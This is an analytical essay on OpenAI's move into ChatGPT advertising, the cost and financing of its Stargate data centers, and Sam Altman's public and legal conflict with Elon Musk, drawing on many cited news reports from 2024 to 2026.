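In 2024 Altman told an audience at Harvard that ads were a "last resort" and that combining them with AI was "uniquely unsettling." That December, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was considering them. Axios' *OpenAI looks at chatbot ads* (2024) warned that ads could make an AI company's interests diverge from its customers'. In March 2025 Altman still preferred commissions and said, "I kind of just don't like ads that much."

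Search Engine Land's *Sam Altman's ChatGPT pivot* reported that by October Altman loved Instagram's ads and thought there was probably "some cool ad product" that would benefit users. It also reported that an internal document projected $1 billion in revenue from free users in 2026. The Decoder had mentioned a similar leaked plan in its report on the June episode. So OpenAI was already counting on money from free users when Altman told Mayne that it had no ad product, though that money could also have come from commissions.

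Altman's tone on advertising changed a great deal between 2024 and late 2025, but he still objected to letting advertisers pay to influence ChatGPT's answers. Calling advertising a "last resort" also left open the possibility that OpenAI would eventually use it, and the cost of compute gave the company a strong reason to do so.

PPC Land reported that on 2 December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and postponed advertising so that staff could focus on improving ChatGPT. On 16 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in the United States. The tests began on 9 February, less than eight months after the episode.

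### How the ads work

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes ads for users on the Free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month. The ads are labeled and visually separate from the answer. More expensive plans have no ads, and Free users can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI doesn't show ads to users who say they are under 18 or who it predicts are under 18, and it keeps ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics.

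OpenAI's design places ads beside the answer, as in the Lisbon example, and the company promised that ads wouldn't influence what ChatGPT recommends. OpenAI's Asad Awan explained how ads are kept separate from answers in episode 13 of the podcast. According to Stellar Moments' *The Thinking Behind Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the model that writes the answer isn't given information about which ad the user sees. To ask ChatGPT about the ad, the user first has to press a button to share it. Awan said OpenAI ranks user trust first, followed by usefulness to the user, value to the advertiser and revenue. Under this ranking, an ad fails if it is so well targeted that people wonder whether their phone is listening, even if they buy the product.

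OpenAI's system chooses ads using the subject of the chat and, depending on the user's settings and country, past chats. Advertisers don't see any of this and receive only totals, such as clicks. OpenAI can therefore truthfully say that it keeps chats private from advertisers, even though it uses them to sell advertising. When Altman defended privacy in the episode, he was discussing a newspaper's access to chats and didn't address their use in advertising.

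OpenAI first charged advertisers $60 per thousand ad impressions and required a minimum commitment of $200,000, PPC Land reported. Within six weeks, the ad test had reached $100 million in annualized revenue, according to *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (Babu, 2026). By 31 August, the annualized figure was $1 billion.

That is about $83 million a month, or less than a dollar a year for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users. The Daily Upside noted that in April OpenAI had expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026. To reach that total, it would have to average more than $500 million a month for the rest of the year, over six times the August rate.

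On 21 October 2026, OpenAI reported in *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* that the service was in 89 countries and that more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. The ads have also become more like those elsewhere on the internet. In February, OpenAI said it would show the most relevant ad first. Osmundson reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026) that by October a separate language model was inferring what users wanted over several messages and running auctions among advertisers. Advertisers can also report sales to OpenAI, which helps the company learn which ads lead people to buy.

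OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which the company began testing in September. Someone who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an AI agent that the advertiser sponsors. An agent sponsored by Hotel B will presumably recommend Hotel B. This doesn't break Altman's rule as long as the traveler knows whose agent she is talking to, but it puts paid AI conversations inside a product whose appeal is that its advice isn't for sale.

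### Whether ads could shape the answers anyway

OpenAI's promise covers payment for a particular answer. NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) raises the harder problem that a company that sells ads may train its model, perhaps without quite meaning to, in ways that increase its ad revenue. Users couldn't detect this because they can't inspect the training.

Advertising could change ChatGPT's answers without the model ever seeing an ad. Suppose OpenAI tests two versions of ChatGPT. One tells a traveler to book Hotel A. The other lists six hotels and invites her to compare them, so she stays longer, sees more ads and clicks on one. If OpenAI keeps the second version because it gets more use and more ad clicks, advertising has changed the answer, although no hotel paid for a recommendation. Altman criticized Google on similar grounds in October 2025, saying that its search ads depend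 on "Google doing badly," since nobody would need to buy a place above the best answer. An ad below ChatGPT's answer is likewise worth more when the answer leaves the traveler undecided.

OpenAI can reasonably point to its advertising principles, which say that it doesn't optimize ChatGPT for time spent. That would rule out choosing the longer version for that reason. Awan argued that ads never become the only incentive because subscribers and business customers also pay for ChatGPT, and that all of these businesses depend on trust. Altman made the argument more bluntly after Anthropic ran commercials mocking ads in chatbots. StationLM quoted him as saying that people "would rightfully stop using the product" if OpenAI did what the commercials showed.

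I find this convincing for crude manipulation, such as a chatbot that interrupts advice about someone's mother to sell a dating site. It is much less convincing for small changes, because people can't leave over something they haven't noticed. OpenAI reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, but those measures don't show whether that trust is justified.

Outsiders can test part of the promise by asking the same questions on accounts with and without ads and comparing the recommendations. That would reveal whether an advertiser had paid to influence the answers on ad-supported accounts. It would miss a change in training that affected every account equally, so NYU Stern wants regulators to require independent audits and to separate the people who optimize ads from those who align the model.

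## Stargate and Elon Musk

OpenAI needed revenue such as advertising partly to pay for compute. The episode's longest chapter, at about eight minutes, covers why the company wanted so much of it. Hamamoto (2026), in *OpenAI's Future Strategy*, paraphrases Altman as describing a large gap between what AI could offer at the time and what it could offer with far more compute. Stargate was his plan for closing that gap. In the episode, he said the first site, in Abilene, Texas, represented about a tenth of Stargate's $500 billion.

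Altman had earlier called Stargate "a very large training and inference system," according to Data Center Dynamics' *Sam Altman muses that after $500bn Stargate OpenAI may raise $5 trillion*. Inference means running a trained model. He had in mind five to ten campuses of at least a gigawatt each.

### Why OpenAI wanted more compute

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying and adding numbers. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token the model writes. So once a model has written three times as many tokens as it trained on, inference has taken about as much arithmetic as training.

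For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that point comes at 45 trillion. In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day. At 500 tokens per answer, the model would generate 45 trillion tokens in 36 days. A reasoning model that wrote 5,000 tokens per message, most of them intermediate steps, would do so in under four. This estimate leaves out the text a model has to read and the many experiments researchers run before a big training run, but it shows why a popular reasoning model needs so many chips.

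Researchers and users also compete for the same chips. DataFunTalk's *Sam Altman Reveals the ‘Stargate’ AI Infrastructure Blueprint and Its $500B Future* reports that Altman described taking compute away from research to meet demand in a Bloomberg interview published the week before the episode. He later argued that decisions about rationing compute "almost always go badly" and that it was best to "flood the market," according to Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*.

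OpenAI has to order computing capacity before the demand for it exists. A large data center takes a year or more to build, and getting electricity to it can take longer, because the developer needs permits, transformers, and either a grid connection or its own power plant. Chipmakers also want orders well in advance. In 2025, OpenAI therefore had to guess how much people would use its models in 2028. If it guessed too low, it would have to limit what users could do, and if too high, it would be paying for idle chips that lose value every year. Altman plainly thought guessing too low was worse, and much of the argument about Stargate is over whether he was right.

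### What a gigawatt means

Companies usually measure a data center's size by the electricity it can draw. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips of the generation OpenAI was installing in 2025 draws roughly 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and other equipment bring that to a little over two kilowatts. A gigawatt, which is a million kilowatts, can therefore run roughly 400,000 to 500,000 of these chips.

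The average American home draws about 1.2 kilowatts over the year, so a gigawatt could supply around 800,000 homes. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) gives a similar ratio, equating 600 megawatts with 450,000 to 600,000 homes.

Gigawatts are a poor measure of computing power, though, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that one site will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s, Nvidia chips from 2022, by the end of 2028. That many H100s would need about seven gigawatts.

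The reported costs are even harder to compare:

| Project | Power | Reported cost | Cost per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, as of the episode | 1.2 GW | about $50 billion | about $42 billion |
| All planned Stargate sites, September 2025 | nearly 7 GW | over $400 billion | over $57 billion |
| Saline, Michigan | 1 GW | at least $46 billion | at least $46 billion |
| Georgia | 3.2 GW | $20 billion or $30 billion | $6 billion or $9 billion |

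Georgia only appears several times cheaper than Michigan. Its figures almost certainly leave out the chips, which account for most of the cost of an AI data center.

### What OpenAI has built

The Abilene site was half-built but already operating when reporters toured it in September 2025 (Oreskovic, 2025). That week OpenAI and its partners announced five more sites. Cheddar's *OpenAI shows off Stargate AI data center in Texas* places them in Shackelford County and Milam County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; Lordstown, Ohio; and somewhere in the Midwest. Together with a separate Nvidia deal, the plans came to 17 gigawatts, which CNBC's *Sam Altman on OpenAI's $850 billion in planned buildouts* (2025) compared with 17 nuclear plants or about nine Hoover Dams.

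Altman's favorite source of electricity is nuclear power, but an expert named Chien told Fortune (2025) that "the numbers just don't match up," because less than one gigawatt of new nuclear power could reach the grid before 2030. Altman seems to have accepted this in the episode, since Hamamoto reports that he called for an energy mix that includes fossil fuels.

The energy mix at the Shackelford County campus is mostly gas. Thomas (2026), in *Texas Clears the Way*, reports that on 19 November the power company VoltaGrid got a permit for 620 gas engines with a capacity of 2,582 megawatts. Its earlier permit, for 709 megawatts, had covered less than half of what the campus needs. Construction was well underway by October. The new permit came at a good time for OpenAI, because Texas's governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, had campaigned on pausing data center permits until the state has new guardrails.

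OpenAI has also added sites. When CNBC (2026) interviewed Altman at the one in Saline, Michigan, on 1 June, its cost was $16 billion plus at least $30 billion more. In July OpenAI announced the Georgia campus. *OpenAI is spending $30 billion* (Collins, 2026) describes the company offering commitments to residents to head off local opposition, while *Новый масштаб гонки за мощностями* (Darth Sahara, 2026) gives the cost as $20 billion and lists 400 permanent jobs. The low number of jobs, one for every eight megawatts, helps explain why residents might need persuading. By November OpenAI was considering calling its data centers "compute campuses" to win people over, according to *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'* (Hale, 2026).

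Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had backed out of a Stargate expansion in Texas because of financing problems. The expansion was apparently the 600-megawatt addition at Abilene from September 2025.

OpenAI nonetheless says it is years ahead of schedule. In January 2025 it promised to secure 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, and its *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* says it passed that mark just over a year later, adding more than three gigawatts in 90 days. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company leased a campus planned for another 10 gigawatts. But "secured" capacity includes unfinished data centers. Friar, the finance chief, said OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of compute in 2025.

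### Whether OpenAI can pay for it

Musk attacked Stargate's finances within hours of its announcement. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote, adding that SoftBank had "well under" $10 billion secured. Altman denied this. When Mayne raised the subject in the episode, Altman said, according to Barchart, that the backers did have the money, though it wasn't just "sitting in a bank account." He said they would spend it over several years and that he wasn't worried about raising it.

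Altman's and Musk's claims are more compatible than they sound. Musk seems to have been right that the partners didn't have $500 billion. But hardly anyone pays for a power station or a railway entirely with savings, and the partners only needed enough money to start each site and a convincing case for borrowing the rest. Two months after Musk's post, SoftBank led OpenAI's $40 billion funding round.

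Lending them the rest became harder to justify as the plans grew. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman Expects to Spend ‘Trillions’ on Infrastructure* (2025) reported that in August 2025 Altman expected to spend "trillions" and said OpenAI was designing "a very interesting new kind of financial instrument" to pay for it. By late 2025, OpenAI planned to spend $1.4 trillion on compute over about eight years and reportedly had about $13 billion in annual revenue. Quartz's *Sam Altman is tired of people questioning OpenAI's business model* reported that when a podcast host who owned OpenAI shares asked how that could work, Altman said revenue was well above that and offered to find him a buyer. Finding a buyer would have shown that investors were still enthusiastic, but not how OpenAI could pay for the compute. By February 2026, OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of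 spending on compute by 2030.

OpenAI's better answer is that more compute brings in more revenue. Altman called compute the "literal key" to revenue growth, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"*. Friar's figures are consistent with this. Between 2024 and 2025, compute roughly tripled from 0.6 gigawatts, and revenue rose from about $6 billion to over $20 billion. The figures don't prove that compute caused the growth, because a surge in demand would have raised both. But OpenAI was short of compute in 2025. It limited image generation in March and held back better models in August, and in September Altman told the Associated Press that the company had been "severely limited." The evidence from 2025 suggests that OpenAI could sell more if it had more chips.

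It's much less clear that this will still be true when the largest sites open. Models keep getting cheaper to run. If the compute needed for each answer falls tenfold and people ask for only five times as many answers, OpenAI will need half as many chips. Altman has bet that demand will grow faster than efficiency since early 2025, when he insisted that big clusters still mattered after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model. So far, use has grown fast enough to support him. He told CNBC in September 2025 that ChatGPT usage had risen tenfold in 18 months. He also expects booms and busts, and a bust would be hard on a company with long leases.

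The Decoder also describes a problem with circular investment. If Nvidia puts $10 billion into OpenAI, which spends it on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia records $10 billion in sales even though no outside customer has paid for anything. This is a reasonable way to finance growth if users eventually cover the cost. If they don't, the investor loses money on its shares just as its biggest customer stops buying. In July 2026, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) relayed a Data Center Knowledge report that Stargate faced serious risks and that its organizers still had to prove they could turn the plan into infrastructure.

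### What Altman said about Musk

In December 2024, Musk had just helped elect Donald Trump and was about to lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body. He also owned xAI, an OpenAI competitor. Altman said it would be "profoundly un-American" to use political power against competitors, but "I don't think Elon would do it," according to Fortune (2024). A month later he repeated the prediction but conceded that it "may turn out to be proven wrong," according to Fortune (2025).

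In the episode, Altman told Mayne he hadn't thought Musk would "abuse his power in the government to unfairly compete," and that he regretted being wrong. He called this unfortunate for the country and said he was grateful that the administration had resisted. Barchart and Benzinga's *Sam Altman Says He 'Didn't Think' Elon Musk Would Abuse Government Power* (2025) give slightly different wording for parts of this but agree on its substance.

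He was talking about Stargate UAE, a data center in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI was planning with the Emirati company G42 and several American and Japanese partners. *The Wall Street Journal* published the allegation on 28 May 2025 in *Elon Musk Tried to Block Sam Altman's Big AI Deal*, by Mattioli, Dawsey and Brown. They reported that Musk told G42 officials on a call that Trump would not approve their plan unless it included xAI. White House officials said Musk was angry to learn that Altman would be on Trump's tour of the Gulf, and joined the trip himself. After Musk complained, Trump and his officials reviewed the terms and went ahead. The partners announced the deal on 22 May, a week later than they had hoped.

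The *Journal* based its account of the call on unnamed sources. CNBC confirmed the main points with an unnamed person, who may have been one of those sources. A senior White House official gave a milder version, in which Musk raised concerns about "fairness for all AI companies." Musk didn't answer either outlet's request for comment. The *Journal* also reported that xAI was on a shortlist of American companies with conditional approval to buy chips for the Emirates, so the agreement didn't exclude it.

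Altman went further than these reports when he said Musk had abused his power in government. Any chief executive may lobby for a share of a deal, but Musk was a government employee and one of the president's closest advisers when he reportedly told a foreign company what the president would refuse to sign. If the *Journal*'s account of the call is right, Altman's description is fair, because the company would have had little reason to heed such a warning from an ordinary competitor. If Musk only asked the White House to treat AI companies equally, Altman exaggerated.

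Musk responded to Altman's remarks by calling him "Scam Altman," Benzinga reported. He had used the nickname before, and in using it again he neither admitted nor denied anything about the call.

### How some reports merged two projects

Benzinga wrote that Musk had allegedly tried to derail OpenAI's "$500 billion 'Stargate' data-center deal." That is the American project, whose funding Musk had publicly criticized in January. The *Journal* alleged that he had applied private pressure over the Abu Dhabi project. Barchart described the Abu Dhabi project accurately but counted it as part of the $500 billion plan.

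The two projects are easy to confuse because OpenAI gave them the same name and they share several partners. But the $500 billion was for data centers in the United States, and G42 was to pay for construction in Abu Dhabi. The Independent's *Musk tried to block massive Trump-backed Mideast AI deal* noted that OpenAI called Stargate UAE its first "OpenAI for Countries" partnership. The projects are linked in that, under the arrangement the *Journal* described, G42 also had to fund a project of similar size in the United States. Readers of the merged version would think Musk had tried to stop $500 billion of American construction, which the *Journal* never reported.

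### The lawsuit

Musk and Altman were also opponents in court. Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, withdrew the case in June and filed a new one in August, according to Hello!'s *AI tech founder beats out Elon Musk*. He accused the company of abandoning its nonprofit mission and wanted to stop it from becoming a more conventional business. In February 2025 he led a group that made an unsuccessful $97.4 billion bid for control of OpenAI. In March a judge refused to block the company's restructuring while the case continued, and in April OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of harassing it for his own benefit. When the episode came out, the two sides were preparing for a trial in spring 2026.

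When Altman told Mayne that Musk competed unfairly, he was repeating much of what OpenAI was arguing in court, and "Scam Altman" summarized Musk's case. Neither man was a neutral witness to the other's conduct, so the *Journal*'s reporting is better evidence of it than anything either of them said.

In April 2026, on Core Memory's *The Great Reset At OpenAI*, Altman said he was worried that Musk would drop the lawsuit before trial. The trial began in Oakland, California, later that month. In May, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its original mission. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed Musk's claims, and Musk said he would appeal.
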